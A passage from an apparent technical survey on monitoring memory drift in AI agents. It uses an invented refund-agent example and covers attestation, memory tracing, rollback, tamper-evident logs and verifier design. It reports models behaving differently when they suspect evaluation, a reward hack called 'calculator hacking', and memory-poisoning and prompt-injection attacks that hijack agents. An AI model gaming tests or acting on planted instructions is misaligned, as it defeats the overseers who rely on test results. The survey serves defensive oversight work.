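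Wang (2026) presents *Nautilus Compass* as a drift detector for coding agents that works without access to the model's internals. It compares each user request with short descriptions of good and bad working habits, such as checking that a program runs or assuming that it does. It takes the three closest descriptions of each kind, averages their similarity to the request and subtracts the bad average from the good one. If the result is low enough, or the request very closely matches a single bad habit, the detector adds a warning to the agent's context.

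On 100 invented requests, half of them bad, the detector reached an AUC of 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen bad request scored worse than a randomly chosen good one 92% of the time (guessing would give 50%). At the best threshold, it classified 84% of the requests correctly. But Wang had expanded the detector's list of bad habits with rephrased versions of requests it got wrong, and acknowledges that 0.92 doesn't estimate how well it would do on new requests. For requests from real sessions, Wang reports 0.83 in the abstract, but the body of the paper describes those results as still to come. Wang estimates that filtering out automatic system messages removed 80% of false alerts, but doesn't report how many remained per session or per request.

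A test of the warnings themselves covered six models and 20 bad requests. On average, the warnings made no clear difference to the models' behaviour, but they made the models more resistant to claims about agreements that never happened.

The main difficulty with using Nautilus Compass for attestation is that its score depends only on the request. If a customer sends the refund agent the same message in March and June, the score will be the same however much the agent's memory has changed. The score may help flag risky requests, but it can't measure drift from a baseline.

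### When to test

Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, propose a schedule for checking agents that office staff build without engineering help. The work began when someone asked how anyone would find out if an agent in an aerospace company's legal department stopped working correctly, and nobody knew. In the framework, each agent has a list of conditions it must meet, and checks run periodically and after any relevant change to its model, data sources, permissions or tools. A failed check on a minor agent may only result in a notice to its owner, while a failed check on an agent in regular business use should go to an administrator and may lead to restrictions on the agent until someone fixes the problem.

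Levy and Berger tried a prototype on six scenarios they wrote themselves, and its findings matched what they expected in all six. They describe this as a test of feasibility and report no detection or false alarm rates. Usefully, the prototype can return "unknown" when it lacks the evidence for a decision. The shop could do the same when a test result is too old.

An agent that learns from its work needs checks scheduled by how much it has written to memory, which the framework doesn't provide. The refund agent's memory may hardly change between daily tests in a quiet week, but the agent could add a thousand notes in an afternoon during a sale. Testing after every 200 new notes, the interval Al-Tawaha and colleagues used in their experiments, would limit how much untested material could build up. The shop should still test by time too, because the provider may change the model when the agent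 has written nothing.

After a change to the model, instructions, tools, permissions or retrieval settings, the shop should run the full baseline set before the agent goes back into use. A few daily probes are not enough, because a new component can affect every case.

The best timing for the daily probes depends on the kind of drift. With a gradual rise to 5%, the delay depends mostly on the number of runs. If the agent suddenly starts granting half of all forbidden refunds, seven violations in 14 runs push a fresh score to about 107, and nearly all the delay comes from waiting for the next test. Ten runs every four hours use the same daily total as 60 at midnight and would usually reveal the change within about eight hours. The shop can also add runs when the score starts to rise and keep the 1% guarantee, as long as it bases that decision only on past results and counts every run.

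### Agents that recognise tests

Probe results can mislead if the agent behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning. These results show that models think about being tested, but not how much this changes their behaviour.

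Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring an effect. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

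In another LessWrong post, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and tested this one sentence in a single environment, an obvious and unusual trap, so the size of the effect may differ on other tasks.

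Agents can also do worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this in all six models they compared, using safety tests and similar situations from real use at OpenAI. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. The models with the largest gaps also stated a wrong objective most often in their reasoning.

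These findings are compatible with the Fable result. The sentence added there announced a test, but it also revealed that the test measured behaviour. The refund agent might therefore refuse more often if it guesses that a probe checks the refund policy, and pay more often if it guesses that the probe tests friendliness.

Comparing live results with a baseline removes some of this bias. If the agent was just as cautious with probes in staging, the bias affects both results about equally, and the comparison can still reveal a change caused by the agent's notes. But the measured rate may be too far below the true rate to support the 5% claim. Memory could also make the agent better at recognising probes than it was in staging, because it now has three months of real customers to compare an invented one with.

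*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) examined both the tendency and the ability of four models to tell tests from deployment. The shop could measure this ability by showing a copy of the agent a mixture of probes and real requests and asking which are probes, first in staging and then with the live memory. If the agent's guesses are more accurate with the live memory, the shop should have less confidence in the comparison with the baseline.

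### Probes drawn from real cases

Probes taken from real requests should be harder to recognise than purpose-built tests. They also give a better idea of how often particular failures occur in ordinary use. Purpose-built tests may be a poor guide to this because, as OpenAI points out, their designers usually have those failures in mind.

The best evidence on this approach comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI. They took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They used the replies to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release, then checked the predictions against real traffic. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

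When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the predictions got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The new model suspected a test about as often in the simulated conversations as in real ones, and far less often than in traditional tests.

Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its largest error concerned "calculator hacking", a way an earlier model had learned to game the reward. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, including differences in the tools. They estimate that with a perfect copy of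 the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The refund shop could use the same method but keep the model fixed and change the memory. Its stand-in tools would need particular care, because the refund agent uses tools in every case, while most of OpenAI's evidence comes from ordinary chat. If the test database responds differently from the real one, the shop may measure the agent's reaction to the test database instead of the effect of the agent's notes.

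If a probe is based on a real case, an agent with memory may already have a note about that case and its outcome. The probe would then test whether the agent can look up its earlier decision. To avoid this, the shop can use requests that staff handled, or change the names, goods and dates enough that the harness no longer retrieves the old note.

New cases also differ from those in the baseline, so the shop should run each one twice, once with the live memory and once with a frozen memory from staging. If the agent pays more forbidden refunds with the live memory across many such pairs, the difference can't be due to harder customers. This doubles the number of runs, and the method works only while the provider still offers the approved model.

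## Tracing drift to memory entries and deciding what to do

An alarm shows that the refund agent now behaves differently in tests, but not why. The cause could be the model, a tool, the customers' requests or the agent's notes, and each needs a different remedy. For example, deleting notes won't help if the provider has changed the model.

Suppose a test of the live agent produced 20 forbidden refunds in 400 hard cases. That exceeds the alarm limit of 16 but doesn't show whether the agent still meets its 5% claim. The shop starts with the causes that are easiest to check, using the copy of the memory it kept from the test.

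### Ruling out the other causes

Comparing the running agent with its manifest would reveal new instructions, a different retrieval setting or an update to one of the shop's own tools. To catch changes a supplier hasn't disclosed, the shop also sends each tool a few fixed requests and compares the answers with recorded ones. It can monitor the provider's endpoint for changes to the model.

Customers' requests can directly cause an alarm only if the alarm came from live records. To check for this, the shop replays recent requests with a frozen staging memory. If forbidden refunds are just as common in the replay, the agent's notes did not cause the alarm. Requests can also affect the agent through its memory, since notes from many late returns in January may still make it lenient in April.

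### The memory-swap comparison

The deciding test runs the same 400 cases with the current memory, a staging memory and no memory, keeping the model, instructions and tools the same. The best staging memory to use is the one aged by three simulated months, because it holds about as many notes as the current one. With the short starting memory, a difference in results could come from the amount of text rather than its content.

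In this invented example, the results point to the notes.

| Memory | Forbidden refunds at staging | Forbidden refunds today |
|---|---|---|
| Current | – | 20 |
| Aged three months in staging | 5 | 6 |
| None | 2 | 2 |

The two older conditions give nearly the same results as they did in staging, so the model and tools probably behave as before. The shop can also compare the memories case by case. Suppose three cases went wrong with both the current and the staging memory, 17 only with the current one and three only with the staging one. If the notes made no difference, each of the 20 cases that went wrong with only one memory would be equally likely to have done so with either. The chance that 17 or more of them would go wrong with the current memory would be about 0.1%.

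If the agent issued about 20 forbidden refunds in all three conditions, that would suggest a changed model or tool, or a fault in the test setup. If it issued about 20 with either memory but did well without any memory, a changed component may be handling notes differently. For example, a new model release may follow remembered text more readily.

The act of loading a different memory can disturb an agent, for instance by resetting the dates the harness uses to rank notes. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), a study of robots that act on a record of past events, includes a control for this. The researchers replaced a robot's history either with its own or with one from a run with the opposite target. The other run's history steered the robot towards the wrong target. The shop can run the own-history control by exporting the live memory and loading it back through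 the steps it uses for the staging memory.

### Testing single notes

Retrieval records narrow down which notes could have caused the drift. The harness fetched three notes for each of the 17 cases that failed only with the current memory, so at most 51 of the agent's 5,000 notes were involved.

The logs can't show which of the notes mattered. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) proves that when every run retrieves the same number of entries, the logs leave the effect of every entry undetermined. If the refund agent is wrong in 6% of cases, it might be wrong that often without the notes, or each of the three notes might add two percentage points, and the logs would look the same. Logs also can't separate the effects of two notes that the harness always retrieves together. To find out which notes mattered, the shop has to change the memory and run the agent again.

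*Is this machine playing?* (2026) gives a harmless example. Agents in a simulated world kept notes for 30 hours while they learned tasks such as building towers from blocks. The researchers then erased every mention of one technique, a way to make extra blocks, from one agent's files. The agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on three other goals didn't change. Those other scores matter because if they had all fallen too, the result would be little evidence of what the erased text did.

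The shop can replay each failed case with one note removed. The harness must not fetch another note in its place, or the test would change two things at once. The replay must also start before the agent first read the note. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) points out that an agent can still act on guidance after the text has left its input, perhaps because it has already made a plan.

One correct replay is weak evidence that a note caused the failure. If a case normally goes wrong 85% of the time, three correct replays in a row would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time. Testing 51 notes three times each takes 153 runs, less than three days at the shop's usual rate, and has about a one in six chance of wrongly implicating at least one note. The shop should also rerun each case with all its notes in place, since some of the 17 may have failed by chance.

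### Predicting which entries do harm

Removing a whole note also removes anything useful in it. An alternative is to neutralise the note by rewriting it without the suspect part. *DriftGuard* does this systematically, then trains a model to predict the results of replays so a live agent doesn't have to wait for them.

To produce the training data, the researchers return an agent to the moment before an action and let it continue twice. One continuation uses the original entries, and in the other a language model has neutralised one of them. The agent, tools, surroundings and random seed are the same in both. The comparison produces a memory drift score, which consists of four yes-or-no answers:

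- whether the agent's next action changed, in its choice of tool, the details or the order of steps
- whether an attack that had succeeded now failed
- whether a rule violation disappeared
- whether a task that had failed now succeeded.

The researchers repeat each pair three times and take the majority answer on each of the four points. They then train a 7-billion-parameter risk model to predict those answers from what is known before the agent acts. An entry's risk is the highest of the four predicted probabilities. They choose a threshold on separate data and freeze it before the test, so nobody can adjust it after seeing which entries it flags. In live use, the system rewrites every entry at or above the threshold. This adds about 1.5 seconds per task, while replaying every candidate takes roughly 20 times as long.

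The hardest benchmark was MPBench, a collection of memory attacks. With agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the risk model's average precision was 0.24, compared with 0.13 for Claude Opus 5 prompted with worked examples and 0.04 for random ranking. Average precision is the share of flagged entries that are harmful, averaged as the threshold is lowered until every harmful entry is flagged. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless entries, the risk model found 55% of the harmful ones.

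With the same share of harmful entries, a store of 5,000 would contain about 206. The operator would find 114 of them, miss 92 and flag about 480 harmless entries. If only five entries were harmful, the operator would find about three of them in a list of 500 flagged entries. The operator can use scores like these to decide which entries to investigate first, but not to justify deleting any. The refund shop does better by starting with the 51 notes from its failed cases, which are few enough to test directly.

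The benchmarks also consist of deliberate attacks. The rewriter's instructions are to change malicious or unsafe content and preserve harmless facts. The invoice agent's note that Northgate invoices were always approved was true when the agent wrote it, so the rewriter might leave it unchanged, and the two continuations would then match.

Results for this kind of tool vary greatly between tests. *MemAudit* (2026) ranks suspect entries after a failure, and on its own question-answering test it cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 70% to zero. When Wang, Yu and colleagues adapted it for a different benchmark in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), it removed only 31% of the faulty entries.

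### Blaming the model for a memory fault

An investigator who skips the memory swap can easily blame the wrong component. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 failures in a team of three agents with a shared memory, all caused by a single planted entry. It tested three published methods for finding the source of a failure from its logs. One method attributed all 64 failures to the model, another attributed 32 to it, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. Retraining the model would leave the entry in place, and the failure would return.

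Safety classifiers did not help much either. According to the abstract, four of them made no detections at 510 checkpoints, but the detailed results support this for only two, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the final outputs. WildGuard flagged 30% of the final outputs and 14% of the entries when they were first stored. The entries read like ordinary company policy, so the text contained little for a classifier to flag.

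A removal test did much better. It removes entries one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and reruns the work until the harm stops. It found the responsible entry in 21 of 24 scenarios (87.5%) and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones. With so few harmless scenarios, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 20%. In the three scenarios it missed, the model kept revealing patient identifiers after the entry was removed, apparently because it had learned to do so from other clinical text in memory.

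Ahad and colleagues also propose monitoring how widely the agents retrieve each entry. To affect all three agents, an entry has to be retrieved for three different kinds of query, while the legitimate documents in their tests were retrieved for one at most. The measure separated planted entries from legitimate documents perfectly. They also tested 25 versions of the planted entries rewritten to match fewer kinds of query, and none both fell below the detection threshold and caused harm. But the argument covers only single entries, so several narrow ones, each aimed at one agent, could do the same damage without any one of them being retrieved widely enough to detect.

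It also works poorly for the refund agent, because a good general lesson should be retrieved often and a bad note about garden furniture may be retrieved only when a case involves garden furniture. Wide retrieval is still a reason to test a note early.

### Notes that act as a group

Removing notes one at a time fails when several of them have the same effect. Suppose notes A and B both record that staff make exceptions for garden furniture, and either is enough to make the agent pay. Let v be the share of correct decisions, so that v = 1 with neither note and v = 0 with A, B or both. The effect of A measured by removal is

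v(A and B) − v(B only) = 0 − 0 = 0

and the same holds for B. Both notes look harmless.

*MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adding the notes in different orders and averaging the change each one makes. This average is called the Shapley value. Adding note A first drops v from 1 to 0, but adding it second changes nothing because v is already 0. The average effect is −½ for each note, so the method implicates both.

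The test used 745 cases with planted faults, 285 of which contained two interchangeable faulty entries. In those 285, one-at-a-time removal found 12% of the faulty entries and restored the correct answer in 6% of cases. The Shapley method, estimated from 16 random orders, found 83% of the faulty entries and restored the correct answer in 68% of cases. The refund agent retrieves only three notes per case, which makes eight combinations, so the shop could try them all. Running each combination three times for 17 cases takes 408 runs, or about a week.

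Two notes can also cause harm only in combination. Taking out either note stops the harm, so removal should in principle expose the pair. But it never identified exactly the right pair in the 85 such cases that Yang and colleagues tested. A shop that approves new notes by testing each one separately would miss the problem, since each note is harmless without the other.

A habit built from a hundred accurate notes about generous refunds is harder still to trace, because no small combination of notes accounts for it. The shop can load saved copies of the memory to look for the period when the habit formed. With 90 daily copies, it tests the 17 failed cases on the middle copy, then on the middle copy of whichever half contains the change, and keeps halving. Seven rounds are enough to find the day, which takes about 360 runs at three runs per case. If the results worsen gradually from copy to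 copy, there is no single day to find, and the shop has to decide how much of the memory from that period to discard.

### Limiting the damage in the meantime

The shop can't leave the agent's permissions unchanged for the week or more this takes. The steps O'Reilly proposes, from closer review to suspension, don't depend on knowing the cause. For the refund agent, they might look like this.

| Finding | Response until the shop finds the cause |
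|---|---|
| Behaviour has shifted, but the agent clearly meets its claim | Run more probes, and have staff check a sample of refunds |
| Alarm, with the claim undecided | Staff approve refunds above £50, and the agent saves no new general lessons |
| Claim broken | The agent only suggests refunds |
| Hard rule broken, or the decline continues under restrictions | Suspension |

Nobody has tested these particular steps. Stopping new lessons matters because an agent with a bad habit keeps producing notes that support it.

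Another quick response is to restore the last memory state that passed its tests, which is reasonable where mistakes have serious consequences. This works only if that state was saved. *ChronoMem* (2026) reports that current agents typically add to or overwrite their memory without keeping versions, and it adds snapshots and a version history to an existing agent framework.

### What rollback costs

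The refund agent writes 5,000 notes in three months, so restoring its memory from three weeks ago would remove about 1,200 of them, nearly all probably sound. Wang and colleagues measured this kind of loss in 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases with GPT-4o. They planted the faults and identified the faulty entries for every method in the table. They counted a case as recovered if the agent then gave the correct answer.

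| Repair | Cases recovered | Recovered cases that failed again | Harmless entries kept | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 41% | 20% | 0% | 4 |
| Delete the entries the agent had retrieved | 34% | 43% | 79% | 4 |
| Remove the faults and redo only the affected steps | 85% | 27% | 100% | 6 |
| Remove the faults and redo nearly every step | 84% | 7% | 100% | 24 |

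Clearing all memories did badly, presumably because it destroyed ones that many correct answers depended on. With the targeted repair, more than a quarter of the recovered cases fail when someone asks the same question again. Redoing nearly everything prevents most of these relapses but takes about four times as many model calls.

A bad entry may also have spread before anyone finds it. The refund agent might have put the garden-furniture exception into a weekly summary, and the shop's chat assistant might have copied the summary. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested six memory systems after a source was deleted, corrected or replaced. Between 70% and 94% of the affected material, including summaries, stored results and learned skills, remained available to the agent.

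Their remedy is to withdraw the source and everything derived from it at once, rebuild what they can from sound material, and return only the rebuilt items that pass checks. With complete records of what came from what, nothing outdated remained available. When 1% of these links were missing from the records, 18% of the affected material remained available. The repair recovered only 5% to 45% of the items it might have rebuilt, depending on the benchmark and the type of change.

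The shop may not need to withdraw every derived note. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), a more selective repair fixed 97% to 100% of the wrong entries and left 44% to 45% of the derived material untouched. A summary that mentions the furniture note may still be correct if it is also based on the written returns policy. As a precaution, the shop could withdraw all derived notes first, then restore the correct ones as it checks them.

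Some effects of a false memory can't be undone. In the running example of *MemTX* (2026), an agent holds a false belief about refund eligibility. The system revokes the belief and quarantines summaries and shared copies based on it, but it can only flag a refund that the agent has already paid, and it can't find copies whose origin nobody recorded. After a rollback, the shop's staff therefore have to recheck refunds made since the last good test and tell whoever runs the chat assistant which notes to look for.

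### Returning the agent to service

OWASP requires a new attestation and a human's approval before an agent returns to service. For the refund agent, the new attestation starts by checking every component against the manifest, since someone may have changed a setting during the investigation.

The repaired agent then has to pass fresh probes. The test should include the 17 failed cases, but the shop chose its repair to fix them, so passing them proves little about other cases. The agent must also pay at most 11 forbidden refunds in 400 newly drawn cases, a result that would raise no alarm and would support the 5% claim. The shop should also check that the agent hasn't started refusing valid requests, since an agent that refused every request would pay no forbidden refunds either.

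A named person reviews the cause, the repair and the results, and decides whether to restore the agent's permissions. If nobody found the cause, good test results after a rollback may only mean that the problem hasn't had time to develop again. Repaired cases often failed again in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so it makes sense to restore permissions in stages and repeat the full test after the next 200 notes.

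### Accepting harmless drift

Some changes traced to memory entries don't need repair. Suppose staff have often overturned the agent's decisions about damaged electronics, and the agent has noted that it should refer such cases to them. It now refers 18% of cases, up from 12%, while forbidden refunds remain as rare as before. The memory swap confirms that the notes caused the change, but removing them would also bring back the mistakes that staff had been correcting.

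The shop may well prefer the new behaviour, but it should say so instead of quietly widening a limit until the alarm stops. A short record would give the old and new rates, the notes responsible, the test results, the person who approved the change and the date. It should also state that customers with damaged electronics now wait longer for an answer. The shop can then set a new baseline for handovers and keep the original for comparison. Anyone who relied on the earlier approval also needs to see the record, since a delivery partner that planned for 12% of cases going to staff may not cope with 18%.

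## Making the evidence checkable by outsiders

Companies that depend on the refund agent may want to check its test results without having to trust the shop. Suppose a payment company lets the agent send refunds without human approval only while the agent has a current attestation. The shop then has a motive to change an unfavourable result, test an old copy of the memory, or repeat a test until the agent passes. A well-designed record makes each of these harder to hide.

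### The attestation record

In this invented example, the verifier is an outside auditor. The hashes are shortened.

| Field | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent 1 |
| Manifest | Version 4, hash 7c1e… |
| Memory state tested | Hash 91b0…, copied 1 December 2026 at 09:00, after memory change 5,040 |
| Probe set | Hard refund cases, version 3, hash e4a2… |
| Baseline | Version 2, alarm at 16 forbidden refunds in 400 runs |
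| Results | 7 forbidden refunds in 400 valid runs (95% interval 0.7% to 3.6%), 3 void runs |
| Finding | No alarm, 5% claim met |
| Test number | 31, with the hash of record 30 |
| Verifier | Name of the auditor and its public key |
| Issued | 1 December 2026 at 18:00 |
| Expires | 8 December 2026 or at memory change 5,240, whichever comes first |
| Signature | The verifier's signature over all the fields above |

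All 400 runs used one copy of the memory, unlike the daily probes, which use a new copy each day, so the result applies to a single memory state. The record expires after 200 changes to the memory. The agent writes about 55 notes a day, so it will usually reach that limit in less than four days.

The payment company checks the signature, compares the manifest hash with the version it agreed to, and makes sure the record hasn't expired. It can also apply a stricter standard than the shop's. If it requires good evidence that the rate is below 3%, this record isn't enough, because the interval extends to 3.6%.

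### Hash-chained memory logs

To check the expiry limit, the payment company needs a trustworthy count of memory changes. A hash-chained log can provide one:

1. The log starts with h₀, the hash of the starting memory listed in the manifest.
2. Each time the agent adds, changes or deletes a note, the harness writes a log entry with a number, the time and a hash of the note's text. It stores the text separately.
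3. The harness then computes hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ), where H is the hash function, so each hash depends on every entry before it.
4. Every hour, the harness sends the latest hash to someone outside the shop.

If someone at the shop edits entry 4,000, its hash changes and so does every later one. The editor can recompute them all, because computing a hash requires no secret, but the results won't match the copies held outside. In *Cognitive Behavioral Provenance and Integrity (CBPI) for Autonomous AI Agents*, Reilly (2026) calls the fourth step anchoring and proposes using a public blockchain, or a public log that nobody can edit. With hourly anchoring, the shop can still alter entries from the past hour unnoticed.

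The verifier can also rebuild the memory from the log and the stored texts, then compare it with the copy it received for testing. A mismatch means something changed the memory without a log entry. But other things also shape an agent's behaviour, and Reilly calls completeness the weakest property of such logs. If feedback reaches the agent through an unrecorded channel, the log looks the same as if there had been no feedback.

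An intact chain proves that nobody has altered the log since the last anchoring, but not that the notes are true or harmless. The note that garden furniture always qualifies for a refund, for example, would pass every check.

### Signatures and the keys behind them

Signatures can show who wrote each entry. The signer makes them with a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. For the refund agent, the harness would send each entry's hash to a signing service on another machine. The service would confirm that the request came from the harness, sign the hash and return the signature.

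The agent must not be able to reach the private key. An agent that can run commands might find a key stored in a file and use it to sign false entries. A hardware module prevents anyone from copying the key, but the signing service must also refuse the agent's requests for signatures. Reilly also requires the log to be stored where the agent can't write. In *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, Sharif (2026) is less strict about signing and lets the host system forward events that the agent signed itself. The payment company would be wise to accept only events the host signed.

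A valid signature proves that someone with access to the key approved exactly this text. The shop could sign a false entry, and the signature would still be valid.

### Trusted hardware and Proof-of-Guardrail

A signature also doesn't prove which program produced a result. To prove that, a company can run the program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a computer that protects a running program even from the machine's owner. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses one to expose developers who advertise a safety filter, or guardrail, but don't run it. The developer can keep the agent itself private.

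1. The developer loads a public program that contains the guardrail into the protected area, and the hardware computes the program's hash.
2. The program loads the private agent and puts its inputs and outputs through the guardrail.
3. For each response, the hardware signs a document containing the program's hash and a hash of the user's message and the response.
4. The user computes both hashes independently, compares them with the document and checks the signature.

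The researchers tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. They modified the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100, and the user's check caught all 210 changes. Guardrail checks and responses took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and signing added a tenth of a second. The larger server cost 18.5 times as much per hour, but still only about $140 a month.

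Jin and colleagues warn developers not to present such a proof as proof of safety. One guardrail they used caught only 54% of unsafe content, so a valid proof can come with a harmful response. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can look for ways around it. A flaw in the public program might let the agent bypass the guardrail from inside the protected area. Users also have to trust Amazon to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys.

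Like a matching manifest, the proof doesn't limit what the agent's notes can contain. The hash doesn't cover the agent's instructions either, because the hardware computes it before the program loads the agent.

The shop could use the same hardware for its probes. A public test program would load the memory copy, run the cases, count the forbidden refunds and include the memory's hash in the signed document. The payment company would then know that the published scoring code produced the count from that memory, without seeing any customer's details. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work that uses a similar method to prove that a model has passed an audit, but extending this to an agent's memory is only a suggestion. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the payment company also has to trust the provider about which model answered. The hardware can't show whether the 400 cases were good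 tests.

### AEGIS and the authorised job

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, use the term behavioural attestation for a different check, which compares an agent's observed actions with the job it is authorised to do. Their system, AEGIS, protects shared supercomputers from agents hijacked by instructions that an attacker has hidden in their data or tools. Ordinary access controls don't stop a hijacked agent because it still has valid credentials.

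In AEGIS, each job has a signed profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, and how much data it may send. A monitor in the operating system records what the agent does, so the check doesn't depend on the agent's report of its behaviour. Every second, the monitor sends signed evidence to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also looks for agents passing data to each other, and it records its decisions in a hash-chained log. Depending on the violation, AEGIS can slow the job down, cut off its file access, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

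The researchers ran four attacks, three times each, on a real machine. Two planted instructions in shared files or in a shared temporary folder, one used a compromised tool, and one had several agents cooperate to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected every attack at its next check. This took about half a second because the researchers started the attacks midway through the one-second interval between checks. By then the agents had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, enough for a password.

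On recorded versions of the four attacks, three conventional defences each detected two, and a tool that analysed each agent separately detected none. AEGIS raised no alerts on six harmless workflows containing 42 actions, but this is a small test. Even if it raised false alarms in a third of all harmless workflows, it would have about a 9% chance of raising none in six.

Li and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the rules that caught them. The tests therefore show that AEGIS can enforce a good profile quickly, but not that operators will write good ones. They acknowledge that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile, and that AEGIS relies on an uncompromised operating system and job scheduler.

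AEGIS would probably miss the refund agent's drift, because when the agent pays a forbidden refund, it still reads the usual database and calls a payment tool it is allowed to use. AEGIS could catch the payment only with a rule that identifies forbidden refunds, and that rule would belong in the payment tool anyway.

### Three IETF drafts

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF. An individual draft is a proposal that the IETF hasn't endorsed, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for signed records of what agents do. Like AEBA and CBPI, it is a proposal and not a standard.

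| Draft | What it records | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AEBA (Sharif) | Signed events such as tool calls, payments and deployment changes, for comparison with earlier behaviour | Version 01, expires 27 February 2027 |
| CBPI (Reilly) | The feedback an agent received after deployment, and who gave it | Version 00, expires 27 January 2027 |
| Verifiable agent conversations (Birkholz and colleagues) | Messages, tool calls and reasoning | Version 00, expired 29 August 2026 |

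AEBA includes a signal for abrupt shifts in behaviour that occur without a signed deployment event. In an example from the draft, an online shop's agent normally makes payments of around $40, mostly through one payment service. Hidden instructions then make it try to send $5,000 repeatedly to a new recipient through another service, which changes several measures at once. For slower changes, AEBA requires a long-term baseline, preferably covering 90 days, but a baseline that keeps moving forward will adapt to those changes. Sharif acknowledges that AEBA can't detect a harmful agent that always stays within its baseline.

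CBPI addresses the problem of memory more directly. Each entry records the situation, what the agent did, the feedback that followed and who gave it. In Reilly's example, an agent is penalised 41 times in a week for passing cases to humans and rewarded only three times. Each penalty may be reasonable, but together they could teach the agent to stop asking for help. The refund shop might find the same pattern if its staff kept complaining about handovers.

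The draft borrows its theory from behavioural psychology. It cites studies of animals and people but no experiments with AI agents, so its predictions may not hold for language models. Lessons an agent draws for itself are another problem, because there is no outside source of feedback to sign for them. CBPI requires the log to include an agent's changes to its own memory, but Reilly concedes that there is "no complete solution" for an agent that shapes its own behaviour. Most of the refund agent's drift would come from lessons it drew for itself.

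Of the three, the conversation format makes the least attempt to judge behaviour. In slides for a March 2026 meeting, Birkholz and colleagues described it as proof that "recorded = actual behavior", which overstates what signatures can do. They also asked the IETF for a dedicated working group, or else a place in vCon, an existing group that is standardising conversation records. vCon discussed the format in July as a possible extension, but the IETF minutes record no decision to adopt it.

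None of the drafts defines a record of probe results for a particular memory state. CBPI comes closest. It ties any summary of behaviour used as evidence to an exact point in the log, but the summary comes from live work rather than fixed probes.

### Who should be the verifier

The agent can't verify itself, even if it reports honestly. A refund agent with the garden-furniture note would report that its refunds followed the policy, because the note has changed its understanding of the policy.

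The shop's staff can read the payment record instead, but they have an interest in the result. AEGIS avoids this conflict because the computing centre runs the verifier while its users run the agents. AEBA allows one company to fill every role. Reilly requires the party that anchors the log to be independent of those who give the agent feedback. Jin and colleagues chose trusted hardware partly because users across platforms have no auditor they all trust.

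The payment company has good reason to find errors if it bears some of the losses, so it could test the agent itself or pay for the auditor. An auditor that the shop chooses and pays may worry about losing the contract. Even an independent verifier depends on the shop to hand over the right memory. The following procedure, which is untested, would make cheating harder:

1. The verifier asks for the memory without notice and checks its hash and change number against the anchored log.
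2. The verifier draws the cases at random only after it has received the copy.
3. The verifier numbers every test and publishes a record of each one, including failed and abandoned tests.

The third step matters because an agent can pass by luck. An agent whose true rate of forbidden refunds has risen to 4% still has about a 12% chance of paying 11 or fewer in 400 runs. With five secret attempts, the chance of at least one such result is about 47%.

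A dishonest shop could also keep a clean memory for the verifier and use a different one with its customers. The payment company can check for this by comparing the refunds it processes with the log. The agent writes a note after every case, so each real refund should have a matching entry.

### How published probes lose value

If the verifier publishes its cases, the shop can add notes with the right answers, or the cases can end up in the next model's training data. The agent might then handle those 400 cases well and still mishandle similar ones.

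Under a related rule from Sharif, operators must not publish alarm limits to agents or unknown outsiders, and tests should include some random sampling so that a compromised agent can't learn to stay just below a limit. This is hard to reconcile with publishing each limit's error rates so that others can judge it. The verifier can give the limits and error rates to the payment company and other known relying parties, but keep them out of the agent's memory and tools.

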